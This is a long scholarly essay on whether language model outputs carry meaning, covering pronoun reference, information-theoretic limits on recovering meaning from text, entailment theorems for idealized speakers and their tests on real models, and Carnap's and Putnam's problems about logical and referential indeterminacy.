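Pronouns seem harder to explain without appealing to speakers' intentions. Stone and Stojnić respond with a sentence from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People hear this as a mistake, as if the speaker had called Reagan "her", although the speaker obviously means Thatcher. If intention determined what pronouns refer to, the sentence should sound fine. Stone and Stojnić infer that, by a rule of English, a pronoun in object position refers to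 the first clause's object when the second clause draws a parallel with the first.

In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", the rule determines who "him" is only once the relation between the clauses is settled. If the sentence compares what Phil and Liz did, "him" is Stanley. If Liz was reacting to the tickling, "him" is Phil. The words are compatible with both relations, so for a model's output, something inside the model or earlier in the conversation would have to settle which one holds. Stone and Stojnić give evidence that models distinguish word senses, but less reason to think that models settle relations between clauses.

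They have another argument that does not depend on these details. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT about her essays, and it produced quotations that were not in them. Calling this output false assumes that it means something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can say only that the output is false on its most natural interpretation. For Stone and Stojnić, "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is a true English sentence when Claude outputs it, even if Claude means nothing by it. Their standard for meaning is low enough that a simple program that stitches together and rephrases passages from a corpus would also produce meaningful sentences.

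### What the formal results show

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) ask whether a learner could tell from ungrounded text when two expressions have the same denotation, as "Madrid" and "the capital of Spain" do. According to the summary by Emily Cheng and Ryan Cotterell in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, Merrill and colleagues prove that for some context-dependent languages no learner can, even with unlimited data and some semantic information from outside the text. The proof rules out the claim that text always suffices, but it does not show that text fails for English, or that a learner could not recover most of what matters.

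Cheng and Cotterell themselves study something else, the meaning a speaker intends on a particular occasion. Write $M$ for that meaning, $U$ for the utterance and $C$ for the context, which includes the earlier conversation as well as the physical and social setting. The uncertainty that remains about $M$ after one hears $U$ has two parts:

$$H(M \mid U) = H(M \mid U, C) + I(M; C \mid U)$$

The first part is the ambiguity that remains even in context. The second is the information about the meaning that context adds to the utterance. Suppose half the people who say "A bat is stuck in the window" mean the animal and half mean a baseball bat, and everyone present can tell which. Someone who reads the sentence in isolation has one bit of uncertainty, the amount in a coin toss, and all of it belongs to the second part. Such a reader could not guess right more than half the time, however much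 text they had studied.

Cheng and Cotterell turn this into a ceiling on accuracy. If there are $|\mathcal{M}|$ possible meanings and $p$ is the probability of recovering the right one from any representation of the utterance, then

$$p \le 1 - \frac{H(M \mid U) - H_2(p)}{\log(|\mathcal{M}| - 1)}$$

where $H_2(p)$ is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. Since $p$ occurs on both sides, they solve for its largest possible value numerically.

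Cheng and Cotterell tested the ceiling on Mandarin, in which speakers can leave out a pronoun that the situation makes obvious. For example, a speaker might ask the equivalent of "Have chewing gum?" and let the listener infer "you". The data were 904,996 short lines of television subtitles, each with one pronoun from 12 classes. They used classifiers to predict the pronoun from the internal activations of six models, three of which had also learned from images. A baseline that copies the pronoun when it is present and otherwise guesses "I" scores 0.85. The models did not do considerably better, and all stayed below the ceiling, which they give as 0.93 in one place and 0.94 in another.

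These scores make the task look easier than it is, because 79.7 percent of the lines contain the pronoun. The baseline recovers only about a quarter of the missing pronouns, while the ceiling would allow about two-thirds. Cheng and Cotterell also count only 13 possible forms of utterance, one for each pronoun and one for a missing pronoun. If they computed the ceiling from those forms, the ceiling doesn't account for clues in the rest of the line, and a model that used those clues well could exceed it.

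Colour meanings vary continuously, so a guess counts as right if it falls close enough to the target. In the game that supplied the data, a speaker and a listener saw the same three colour chips, and the speaker described one of them, for example as "Darkish red". Cheng and Cotterell kept 38,975 rounds in which the listener chose correctly, and tried to recover the chip's colour from a model's activations for the message alone. They scaled each dimension of the colour space to run from 0 to 1 and used a tolerance of 0.2. The ceiling was 0.70, and every model fell below it. The human listeners had an easier task, since they only had to choose among the three chips.

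Neither test reveals a problem specific to learners trained on text. A Mandarin speaker who read one subtitle at a time would also have to guess, and the models that were trained on images still failed. The human reader and the models would all lack the scene in which someone spoke the line.

A model that reads a long document or conversation has part of that scene in words. If $K$ is the part of the context it has read, the uncertainty becomes

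$$H(M \mid U, K) = H(M \mid U, C) + I(M; C \mid U, K)$$

and the last term shrinks as $K$ grows. "We were playing cricket in the garden" all but settles what "bat" means in the next sentence. Cheng and Cotterell leave the limits for richer contexts to future work, so their figures of 0.94 and 0.70 do not apply to a model that has read the preceding scene. Their argument still applies to whatever never gets into words, such as a glance or a pointing finger. It matters little for "Madrid is the capital of Spain", which people use to say much the same thing wherever they are.

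### What feedback, images and tools add

If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, text prediction alone leaves most words without the function that reference requires, except perhaps during certain prompts. That concedes much of Bender and Koller's point about training on text. But their view also implies that human ratings can supply this function without the system seeing or touching anything. Mandelkern and Linzen need not concede even that much, because they think a word's history can determine its reference without any such function.

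Training a model on images does less than it may seem to settle whether its words have meaning. A network that learns to match photographs with captions has connected words to further representations, which is only sensorimotor grounding. Still, many details in a photograph of the Puerta del Sol come from the square itself, whereas everything in a written description depends on the writer's choice of words.

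An agent that uses tools to delete a file and then can't open it has used "file" and "delete" in something like Sellars's exit and entry transitions. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that such feedback mostly reaches a model as text. For grounding, though, the cause of an input matters more than its format, and the error message appeared because the file was gone, not because somebody had written about missing files. The feedback alters a model's weights only if developers train on it, and no one appears to have tested how using tools affects a model's representations of words.

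None of these additions would satisfy Hattiangadi and Schoubye. They regard training with human feedback as more training in predicting tokens, and an agent that deletes a file may still intend nothing by the word "file".

Even on the grounding view, tools help more with some words than with others. A model can delete a file itself, but a web search for the capital of Spain mostly returns more sentences people have written, so the model's connection to Madrid still depends on testimony.

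## Whether inferential relations can be recovered from text

One can agree with Bender and Koller that text cannot supply reference and still think it supplies inferential role, but this is not obvious, because people seldom write their inferences down. Hardly anyone explains that a person with two cats has a cat, or lists the inferences that fail. Linguists met a similar problem with grammar. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* cites Mark Gold's 1967 proof that a learner who sees only grammatical sentences, and never finds out which strings are ungrammatical, cannot in general be sure of arriving at the right grammar. The learner has a better chance if it estimates how probable each string is, because a string's rarity is then evidence too.

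Probabilities also help recover inferential relations from text. People mostly say what they believe, so someone who has just said "I have two cats" is unlikely to add "I have no cats". William Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen proved theorems based on this observation in 2022. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu et al., 2024) tested the idea on real models.

### Entailment in the text of truthful speakers

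The simplest theorem is about speakers who are truthful but have no other conversational aims. Each speaker has a complete picture of how things are, called a world. The speaker picks a sentence at random from those that are true in that world, then picks another, and stops on picking an end marker, which counts as true in every world. A corpus consists of texts by many such speakers, whose worlds differ. If $p(xy)$ is the probability that a text begins with sentence $x$ followed by sentence $y$, then

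$$x \text{ entails } y \quad \text{if and only if} \quad p(xy) = p(xx)$$

Suppose there are three equally likely worlds and three sentences besides the end marker.

| World | What a speaker can truthfully pick | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| No cats | "no cats", end marker | 1/2 |
| One cat | "at least one cat", end marker | 1/2 |
| Two cats | "at least one cat", "at least two cats", end marker | 1/3 |

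Only a speaker with two cats can say "at least two cats". This speaker is as likely to go on to "at least one cat" as to repeat "at least two cats":

$$p(\text{two}, \text{one}) = p(\text{two}, \text{two}) = \tfrac{1}{3} \cdot \tfrac{1}{3} \cdot \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{1}{27}$$

So "at least two cats" entails "at least one cat". The converse fails, because a speaker with one cat can repeat "at least one cat" but cannot follow it with "at least two cats":

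$$p(\text{one}, \text{two}) = \tfrac{1}{27} \qquad p(\text{one}, \text{one}) = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} \cdot \tfrac{1}{3}\right) = \tfrac{13}{108}$$

The proof generalizes this reasoning. Let $n(w)$ be the number of sentences true in world $w$, counting the end marker. Where $x$ is true, a speaker says $x$ twice with probability $1/n(w)^2$. The speaker says $x$ and then $y$ with the same probability if $y$ is true too, and with probability zero if $y$ is false. Subtracting one total from the other leaves only the worlds where $x$ is true and $y$ is false:

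$$p(xx) - p(xy) = \sum_{w:\; x \text{ true},\; y \text{ false}} \frac{p(w)}{n(w)^2}$$

No term in this sum is negative, so the sum is zero only if there are no such worlds, that is, only if $x$ entails $y$.

The same probabilities show which sentences exclude each other. "No cats" never occurs with "at least one cat", so $p(xy)$ is zero for that pair. Brandom builds his strictest kind of inference from incompatibility, but in this small language incompatibility cannot distinguish "at least one cat" from "at least two cats". Both are incompatible with "no cats" and with nothing else, so by his definition each would entail the other. He would need a further sentence, such as "exactly one cat", to tell them apart, whereas the frequencies already distinguish them.

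Much everyday reasoning is weaker than entailment. "Madrid is the capital of Spain" supports "The Spanish government sits in Madrid" without guaranteeing it. For these speakers, the ratio $p(xy)/p(xx)$ measures such support. It is 1 when $x$ entails $y$, 0 when they exclude each other, and 4/13 for the step from "at least one cat" to "at least two cats". The ratio can also reflect exceptions. If a speaker has said both that Madrid is the capital and that the government sits in Valladolid, the probability that they then say it sits in Madrid falls to zero. A corpus could therefore, in principle, contain most of what went into the table of inferences about Madrid.

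### Speakers who avoid stating the obvious

Real speakers don't pick true sentences at random. After "I have two cats", nobody would normally add "I have a cat", although it is true. "One is orange" is much more likely because it tells the listener something new. The second theorem therefore uses speakers who follow two of the principles that the philosopher Paul Grice proposed for cooperative conversation, which are to be informative and to be brief. In a world $w$, having said $x$, such a speaker goes on to $y$ with probability

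$$p(y \mid x, w) \propto \exp\left(i(y \mid x, w) - c(y)\right)$$

Here $i(y \mid x, w)$ is the information $y$ gives a listener who has already heard $x$, and $c(y)$ is the cost of saying $y$, which is higher for longer sentences. False sentences mislead the listener, so their information is negative and speakers avoid them.

For such speakers $p(xy)$ and $p(xx)$ can differ just because $y$ is longer than $x$. The theorem cancels this effect by comparing $y$ after $x$ with $y$ after itself:

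$$\hat{E}(x, y) = \log \frac{p(xy)}{p(x\,\text{end})} - \log \frac{p(yy)}{p(y\,\text{end})}$$

If $x$ entails $y$, the score is zero. Adding "I have a cat" after "I have two cats" gains a speaker as little as repeating "I have a cat" would.

The theorem originally also stated that a score of zero proves entailment. Merrill and colleagues report a correction to this claim, since the score can also be zero if $y$ nearly contradicts $x$. The score compares averages over all worlds. If $y$ is false in most of the worlds where $x$ is true, those worlds lower the average, but $y$ is very informative in the few where it is true, which can raise the average back to its value for an entailment. The first theorem has no such exception because its speakers ignore how informative a sentence is.

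A more general result doesn't depend on how speakers choose their words. Suppose that whenever two languages differ in which sentences entail which, at least one text is more probable in one language than in the other. Then the probabilities of texts determine the entailments. The condition is weak, since what sentences mean affects what people say. But the proof shows only that there is a rule for deriving entailments from probabilities. It doesn't give the rule or show that a computer could apply it in a reasonable time.

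### The amount of text required

All these results assume that the learner knows the exact probability of every text. A learner that counts how often sentences occur has only estimates, and the estimates are poor for rare sentences. Most sentences are rare. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen worked out how large a corpus would guarantee a usable score from counts alone. For sentences of $\ell$ words, they estimate that the number of training sentences is about

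$$1280 \times 21^{\,\ell + 1}$$

Each extra word in a sentence multiplies the required corpus by 21. This factor comes from an estimate of how unpredictable English is, based on GPT-3's performance. With a corpus of the required size, the score will be within 1 of its true value about nine times in ten. Four-word sentences need about $10^{10}$ training sentences, roughly as many as GPT-3 learned from, while ten-word sentences need about $10^{17}$, or ten million times as many. "Madrid is the capital of Spain" has six words, so the formula requires more than two trillion training sentences.

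These figures are for guaranteed success, so a learner might succeed with less. But most pairs of sentences never occur in a real corpus, and a learner can't score those pairs by counting them. To learn entailments, it must therefore generalize, for example by treating "Lisbon is the capital of Portugal" as evidence about how sentences of this form behave.

An experiment with an artificial language shows that even crude generalization helps a learner recover entailments from text. The language had three worlds and seven utterances, and simulated speakers produced corpora of between 2 and 10 million texts. One learner counted whole texts, while the other was a trigram model, which estimates the probability of an utterance from the two before it and can therefore assign probabilities to texts it has never seen. Given the same data, the trigram model separated entailments from other pairs more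 clearly and had less difficulty with long texts.

A neural network generalizes far more than a trigram model, but its training does not push it towards good scores. The score depends on $p(yy)$, the probability that someone says the same thing twice in a row. This hardly ever happens in ordinary prose, so a network can predict its corpus very well and still be badly wrong about $p(yy)$.

Some evidence suggests that networks do more than store co-occurrence counts, although it concerns words rather than entailment. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) describes models trained on speech addressed to children, with one token for a word's use in speech and another for the thing in the child's surroundings. Early in training, the models' ability to link the two tokens depended largely on how often they occurred together. Later, the models kept improving in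 ways that these counts didn't explain.

### The test on real language models

Merrill and colleagues computed the score with models from six families, all now old, ranging from GPT-2 (117 million parameters) to Llama-2 (70 billion). They took sentence pairs from four large collections written mostly by crowd workers, the biggest of which has 392,702 pairs, and from five smaller sets that they generated from templates. They measured how often a pair in which $x$ entails $y$ scores higher than a pair in which it doesn't, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 means always.

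In all four large collections, the score separated the two kinds of pair better than chance and better than a baseline that used only sentence length. Models that were better at predicting text also tended to separate the pairs better. In one 12-billion-parameter model that the team examined at many stages of training, results on three of the collections rose sharply after about a billion tokens.

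But the sign was the reverse of what the theory predicted. Speakers who avoid redundancy should rarely say what they have already implied, so entailed sentences should get low scores, but they got high ones. When the team fitted a classifier that learned its own weights for the four probabilities, the weights mostly had the reversed signs too. The result also held when the team left out contradictions, which any truthful speaker avoids, and compared entailed sentences only with sentences that were neither implied nor ruled out.

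Entailed sentences often repeat words from the sentence before them, but the template sentences make it less likely that the models relied only on this overlap. "Olivia saw Mia" entails "Mia was seen" but not "Olivia was seen", though each shares exactly one word with the original. For pairs like this, the reversed score identified the entailed sentence more often than chance.

To measure how often people write redundant sentences, the team took runs of six sentences from books, Wikipedia, news, reviews and a question-and-answer site, and checked whether the first five entailed the sixth. They used two automatic classifiers and then removed errors by hand. Between 0.24 percent of the sentences (on Wikipedia) and 1.88 percent (in one news collection) were entailed. A speaker who avoided redundancy as the theory assumes would produce such a sentence at most about once in 22,000 sentences. About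 44 percent of the entailed sentences repeated an earlier statement, as when a bar reviewer insists that the fruit in the beer was a lemon and not an orange. Another 36 percent were summaries or conclusions, such as the verdict at the end of a paragraph of complaints about oysters.

Repetition could be a precaution in case the listener missed something the first time. The team worked out a version of the score that allows for this by repeating $x$ several times before $y$, but the sign stayed reversed. They think explanation is a more promising answer. People often give their reasons first because a conclusion is easier to take in afterwards, and the reasons then entail the conclusion. If $\Delta(x, y)$ is the effort that hearing $x$ saves a listener in processing $y$, the score becomes

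$$\hat{E}(x, y) = E(x, y) + \Delta(x, y) - \Delta(y, y)$$

where $E(x, y)$ is the score that the original theory predicts. A large saving can outweigh the original effect. The account also predicts that irrelevant material should lower the score, as when "James lives in Tokyo" comes between "Olivia lives in Paris" and "Olivia lives in France". It did so in all the largest models, but not consistently in the smaller ones.

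The reversed sign is less surprising given the first theorem, which assumes speakers who don't mind being redundant. For them $p(yy)$ equals $p(y\,\text{end})$, and $p(xy)$ can equal $p(x\,\text{end})$ but never exceed it. The score is therefore 0 for an entailment and negative otherwise, such as about −1.2 for the step from "at least one cat" to "at least two cats". Entailed sentences get the higher scores, as in the experiment. The result therefore counts against the assumption that people avoid redundancy, but not against the more basic idea that truthful speech leaves traces of entailment in text.

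Neither theorem fits all the results. For sentences with "and" and "or", and mostly for sentences with numbers, the original sign worked better. This makes sense for "or", since someone who has said "I saw James" has little reason to add "I saw James or Olivia". Because the sign varies with the kind of sentence, a learner who did not already know which inferences were good would have trouble choosing it. Merrill and colleagues also acknowledge that the models may have misestimated some probabilities. Networks like these tend to copy from their recent input, which would inflate $p(yy)$ in particular.

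The probability of a sentence is an indirect sign of whether it follows from the preceding text, because a writer could say many other things next. "Madrid is in Spain" follows from "Madrid is the capital of Spain", but so do many other sentences, and each gets only a share of the probability. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) gives this as a reason not to read next-token probabilities as the probability that a statement is valid. It proposes writing down logical relations that ought to hold among a model's predictions and measuring how far they do. For instance, if $a$ and $b$ are paraphrases that call for the same answer, the model should predict that answer after both or after neither.

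The paper points out that this method has its own pitfall, because some relations are easy to satisfy by chance. Suppose a model gives "Madrid" a probability of only 0.1 after each of two paraphrases of a question about Spain's capital. If the two predictions are independent, the model gets both right with probability 0.01 and both wrong with probability 0.81. The predictions therefore agree 82 percent of the time, even though the model rarely gives the right answer. A fair measure has to subtract the agreement that chance would produce. How well current models draw inferences when asked is a separate question from what these probabilities show.

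### Beliefs, lies and shared mistakes

In the theorems, a speaker's world is whatever the speaker believes, and the proofs don't require those beliefs to be true. If 98 percent of the speakers in the example thought they had no cats, instead of a third, every entailment would be the same, whether or not they had miscounted. The entailments therefore don't show which world is actual. The frequencies do show which beliefs are common, and common beliefs are often true, but this depends on how well informed the writers were.

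The proof does require that for every possible situation, at least some speakers believe they are in it. Suppose nobody in the example believes they have exactly one cat, and the other two worlds are equally likely. Then

$$p(\text{one}, \text{two}) = p(\text{one}, \text{one}) = \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot \tfrac{1}{9} = \tfrac{1}{18}$$

and by the theorem's test "at least one cat" entails "at least two cats". A belief that everyone shares thus looks just like a consequence of what words mean. If every writer believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, every sentence in the corpus would pass the test for entailing "Sydney is the capital of Australia". This is Quine's problem again, in a form one can calculate. A learner who has only the probabilities has no way to separate the inferences that fix a word's meaning from opinions that nobody disputes.

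A few exceptions are enough to break the equality, but only slightly. If 1 percent of speakers have one cat and the rest divide evenly between none and two, $p(\text{one}, \text{one})$ is 0.0575 and $p(\text{one}, \text{two})$ is 0.0550. Someone working with estimated probabilities could easily mistake this near-certainty for an entailment. The mistake matters less to Sellars and Brandom than to someone who wants a list of analytic truths, because the material inferences they describe are partly about how the world works. But Brandom also cares about which inferences people are entitled to draw, and the best evidence of that in a corpus may be passages in which people correct one another.

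Lies and fiction do surprisingly little harm to the recovery of inferential relations from text. A liar who claims to have spent the weekend in Valladolid has to stay consistent, and will say that the weekend was in Spain and deny having been in Lisbon. For the purposes of the theorem, the liar is a truthful speaker in a different world. The same is true of a novelist, and fiction can even help. A novel in which Barcelona has become the capital of Spain shows that being the capital is not part of what "Madrid" means, which a corpus of accurate reference books might never show. Inconsistency does more harm. When two people argue about the capital of Australia, the transcript contains contradictory sentences side by side, and a learner that doesn't track who is speaking will conclude that the sentences are compatible.

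So entailment doesn't distinguish truth from lies or shared error, but these may differ in ways that matter for prediction. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. Someone who writes that the Moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat. A model can therefore predict text better by tracking what sort of writer produced it.

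They calculate the benefit for an artificial corpus in which each text makes two factual claims. With probability $\rho$ both claims are correct, and otherwise the answers in both are random. If there are very many possible answers, a model that works out from the first claim which kind of text it is reading reduces its average loss on the second by

$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1 - \rho) \log_2 (1 - \rho)$$

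This comes to one bit when half the texts are reliable, and to only 0.08 bits when 99 percent are.

Ravfogel and colleagues' test on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 fits the hypothesis. The model completed statements about which language someone speaks, and it gave the correct answer about four and a half times less probability after two false statements than after two true ones. Their evidence about real text is weaker. In 2,913 news articles, pairs of events that annotators had marked as certainly false occurred together about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels concern whether an event took place, so an accurate report that a minister did not resign counts as a false event. The pattern may therefore reflect accurate denials clustering in some articles, and doesn't show that false claims cluster.

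Even if falsehoods cluster, a model that sorts writers this way sorts them by how much they agree with the rest of the corpus. In the artificial corpus, the "true" answer is defined as the one that occurs most often with a given subject. If nearly every writer named Sydney as the capital of Australia, the few who wrote "Canberra" would look unreliable, and the model could give less weight to what they wrote on other subjects.

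## Whether inferential relations determine truth conditions

Suppose a model has correctly learned from text every inferential relation among its sentences. Those relations would give the sentences truth conditions only if they singled out the situations in which each sentence is true. They are most likely to do this for logical words such as "and", "or" and "not", because a few rules cover most of their use. Yet the philosopher Rudolf Carnap showed in 1943 that the usual rules do not fix what "or" and "not" contribute to truth.

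### Two strange ways to obey the rules of logic

A valuation assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence of a language. It conforms to the rules of logic if no valid inference leads from true premises to a false conclusion. On a normal valuation, "not p" is true exactly when p is false, and "p or q" is false exactly when p and q are both false. Raatikainen (2008), in *On rules of inference and the meanings of logical constants*, describes two kinds of valuation that conform to the usual rules but violate these conditions.

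One assignment of truth values makes every sentence true, so no inference can lead from truth to falsehood. But it makes both "Madrid is the capital of Spain" and "Madrid is not the capital of Spain" true.

A typical valuation of the other kind makes true exactly the sentences that logic alone can prove. Whatever follows from provable sentences is provable too, so valid inferences again never lead from truth to falsehood. Logic alone can prove neither "Madrid is the capital of Spain" nor its negation, so both are false. But it can prove "Either Madrid is the capital of Spain or it is not", so this sentence is true although both its halves are false.

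The inference rules for "and" determine its truth conditions, since every valuation that respects them makes "p and q" true exactly when p and q are both true. *Categoricity for an inferential $\omega$-logic and in $L_{\omega_1,\omega}$* (2026) notes that the rules for most other connectives do not constrain truth conditions this strictly.

A variant of the second valuation matters more for language models. It counts as true whatever follows from any given set of accepted sentences, rather than from logic alone, and it also respects the rules. Suppose the accepted sentences are the ones that every writer in a corpus agrees on, and nobody ever counted the people in Madrid at noon on 1 May 1603. Then "The number was even" and "The number was not even" are both false, while "The number was either even or not even" is true. So a model could reason flawlessly with "or" and "not" even if "true",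 applied to its sentences, meant only "settled by the corpus". On Arai and Tsugawa's consensus theory, truth would behave this way wherever a community has no settled view.

A deflationist cannot exclude the first valuation by defining "A is true" as A and "A is false" as "not A". These definitions imply that "not A" is false whenever A is true, since A implies not not A. But this does not prove that A and "not A" cannot both be true, because the definition of "false" uses "not", whose meaning is in doubt. If every sentence is true, then "not A" is true for every A, so every sentence is also false in the defined sense. Raatikainen considers adding the principle that a sentence is true if and only if it is not false. This principle also contains "not", and under the definitions it means only that A is equivalent to "not not A", which logic could already prove.

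### Repairs, and what a learner could get from text

Logicians have several ways to exclude the strange valuations. One is to let an inference have several conclusions, and to count it as valid if at least one conclusion is true whenever all the premises are. The pair p, q then follows from "p or q". The second valuation violates this rule because it makes "p or not p" true but both p and "not p" false. Adding an inference from p and "not p" to an empty list of conclusions excludes the first valuation. An empty list contains no true conclusion, so the inference is valid only if p and "not p" are never both true.

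A learner would have trouble finding inferences with several conclusions in text. Writers draw one conclusion at a time, and when they mean that at least one of two things follows, they write "or". Bonnay and Westerståhl (2016), in *Compositionality Solves Carnap's Problem*, suspect that anyone who understands an inference with several conclusions must already understand "or".

A second repair adds rules for denial. Timothy Smiley proposed it, and Ian Rumfitt supplied the notation. Incurvati and Smith (2009), in *Rejection and valuations*, imagine a community whose members put each claim as a question and then answer it, as in "It is warm? No!". Write $+P$ for asserting P and $-P$ for rejecting it. Three of the rules are:

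- from $-P$, infer $+(\text{not } P)$
- from $+(\text{not } P)$, infer $-P$
- from $-P$ and $-Q$, infer $-(P \text{ or } Q)$

An assertion is correct if its content is true, and a rejection is correct if its content is false. If every sentence is true, it is correct to assert "not P" but incorrect to reject P, so the second rule leads from a correct step to an incorrect one. If only provable sentences are true, it is correct to reject "Madrid is the capital of Spain" but incorrect to assert "Madrid is not the capital of Spain", so the first rule also leads from a correct step to an incorrect one.

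Julien Murzi and Ole Hjortland asked why we could not imagine every assertion and every rejection being correct at once, a possibility that would bring back Carnap's problem. Incurvati and Smith answer that the rules explain "not" given an existing practice in which nobody can correctly assert and reject the same thing. This answer is reasonable for people, who can disagree before they learn any logic.

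It is less clear what the repair does for a model. A model can easily learn from text that a speaker who answers "Yes" to a question seldom also answers "No", but this is another relation between words. The repair requires that "No" actually reject something, and whether a model can reject a claim is part of the question of whether it can assert one. The second of the four steps from text to truthful assertion would then depend on the third, much as Brandom would expect, since he explains assertion before truth. Training on checked answers does give a model something closer to rejection than the word "No", because it marks some outputs as wrong.

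Bonnay and Westerståhl leave the rules alone and restrict the valuations. They assume compositionality, which here means that the truth value of "p or q" depends only on the truth values of p and q. Suppose p and q are both false. Replacing q with p then cannot change the value of the whole, so

$$v(p \text{ or } q) = v(p \text{ or } p) = \text{false}$$

The last step holds because "p or p" implies p, and p is false. A sentence that joins two falsehoods with "or" is therefore always false, which rules out the second valuation. The first valuation, which makes every sentence true, is also compositional, so they rule it out by assuming that at least one sentence is false. Together with the ordinary rules, compositionality and this assumption fix the meaning of every connective. They prove a similar result for a richer setting in which the value of a sentence is the set of possible worlds where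 it is true.

Murzi and Topey, in *What Is Carnap's Problem and How Can We Solve It?*, object that this assumes facts about meaning, when the original claim was that use alone fixes meaning. Bonnay and Westerståhl think that anyone learning a language may assume such facts in advance. Text gives only partial support for the assumption. People constantly combine familiar clauses in new ways and readers understand them, which shows that people's use of a compound sentence depends on its parts, but not that its truth value depends on the truth values of those parts. Bonnay and Westerståhl also grant that their learner must already know or guess what kinds of things sentences stand for. A network that predicts tokens has no obvious need to guess that sentences stand for truth values.

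Murzi and Topey prefer a stricter test of validity. Logic has a rule that if q follows from p, one may conclude "if p then q". They require this rule to hold within each valuation separately. Let p be "Madrid is the capital of Spain" and q be "Lisbon is the capital of Spain". The second valuation makes both false, so within it the step from p to q never leads from truth to falsehood, and "if p then q" must be true for the rule to hold. But the valuation makes this conditional false because logic cannot prove it, so the valuation fails the test. (To exclude the first valuation, they treat the logician's symbol for absurdity as punctuation and not as a sentence that could be true.) A corpus contains plenty of reasoning from suppositions, but it shows which arguments people accept, and both strange valuations fit all of those, so the stricter test comes from the logician rather than the corpus.

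Bonnay and Westerståhl show that the inference rules also fail to fix the meaning of "everything". The rules allow it to range over only some of the things that exist, as long as these include everything that has a name. In a language whose only terms are names, "Everyone who lived in Madrid in 1603 has a name in this language" could then be true, even though thousands of those residents left no trace in writing. Bonnay and Westerståhl exclude such readings by assuming that logical words apply in the same way to all objects.

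Del Valle-Inclán finds this inadequate in *Carnap's Problem, Definability, and Compositionality*. Whether "Everything is red" is true depends on every object, not just the one that "it" stands for in "It is red". So if the only values are "true" and "false", compositionality rules out the normal reading of "everything", and adding more values allows additional strange readings. Del Valle-Inclán suggests instead that valid inferences must preserve truth however one reinterprets their names and predicates. This repair comes closest to what a corpus offers, because a learner meets the same pattern of inference with thousands of different names and predicates. But it assumes that names stand for objects and predicates for sets of objects, which nobody has yet shown for a model.

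### The AND-gate

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that a model's "and" means anything, even if the model follows the rules for "and" perfectly. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* they compare the rules with an AND-gate, a circuit that outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1. The 1 and 0 may stand for high and low voltage, or for bright and dim, so the pattern does not make the gate's output about truth. They conclude that "and" expresses conjunction only when it joins things that already express propositions. They argue on other grounds that a model's sentences do not express propositions.

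They are right about the pattern, and could have gone further. The same device is also an OR-gate for anyone who reads its 1s as 0s and its 0s as 1s:

| Inputs | Output | Inputs, reversed | Output, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

So the table does not distinguish "and" from "or". Inference does, because it has a direction. People infer p from "p and q", and if "and" meant "or", this step would lead from truth to falsehood whenever q alone was true. A gate has no premises or conclusions, so the comparison leaves out direction, the feature of the rules that does most to fix what the words mean. It is still an open question whether a model's steps from one sentence to the next preserve truth or something else, such as the approval of raters.

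The argument also gives no independent reason to think that models' words are meaningless, since it leaves open whether the sentences that "and" joins have truth conditions. If "Madrid" inherits its reference from past use, as Mandelkern and Linzen think, those sentences may well have truth conditions, which "and" can then combine.

### Exchanging cats for dogs

Bonnay and Westerståhl expect less from inference for non-logical words. They think we can find out which combination of truth values "and" stands for without looking at the world, but what "red" applies to depends on how the world is. In *Rules, Logic, and Meaning*, del Valle-Inclán regards Carnap's problem as a special case of the indeterminacy of reference.

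Putnam gave the best-known argument for the wider problem. If we swap Madrid and Lisbon in our interpretation of the language, "Madrid" refers to Lisbon and "is the capital of Spain" applies to Lisbon instead of Madrid, so "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is still true. The same works for any swap of objects, as long as we reinterpret every name and predicate to match.

Putnam extended the trick to other possible worlds. In his version, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees in every world where a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree, with suitable references chosen for the remaining worlds. "A cat is on a mat" is then true in exactly the same worlds as before, so its truth conditions are unchanged even though its words often refer to fruit and trees. Someone who cared only about whether a model's sentences were true might accept this.

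A different exchange changes the truth conditions themselves. Pruss (2018), in *World shuffling and quantifiers*, pairs each possible world with another and reinterprets every sentence so that it is true in a world if it used to be true in that world's partner. This preserves all logical relations between sentences. If one sentence was true in every world where another was true, it still is, because the same pairing is used to reinterpret both.

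In the small language about cats that illustrated how to recover entailments from text, the truthful speakers are equally likely to have no cats, one cat or two. In Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, the probability of a text is an average over the speakers' worlds. For these speakers, it depends only on how probable each world is and which sentences are true in it. If we replace each number of cats with the same number of dogs, the world with two cats becomes a world with two dogs and keeps its probability of a third, and "at least one cat" becomes true of people who have at least one dog. Every term in the average stays the same, so every text keeps its probability. For example, "at least two cats" followed by "at least one cat" still has probability 1/27, and "at least one cat" said twice still has probability 13/108.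 A learner who knew the exact probability of every text could not tell whether the speakers owned cats or dogs.

This is consistent with the theorem of Merrill and colleagues, which is about recovering entailments. They write that an ideal model encodes meaning "in this inferentialist sense". The example also supports a claim by Hattiangadi and Schoubye. They imagine a language with English grammar but wildly different meanings, and argue that a model trained on it would end up with the same weights as one trained on English. A network trained on the texts of cat owners could be identical to one trained on the texts of dog owners who use "cat" for dogs, like the two networks trained on writing from Earth and Twin Earth.

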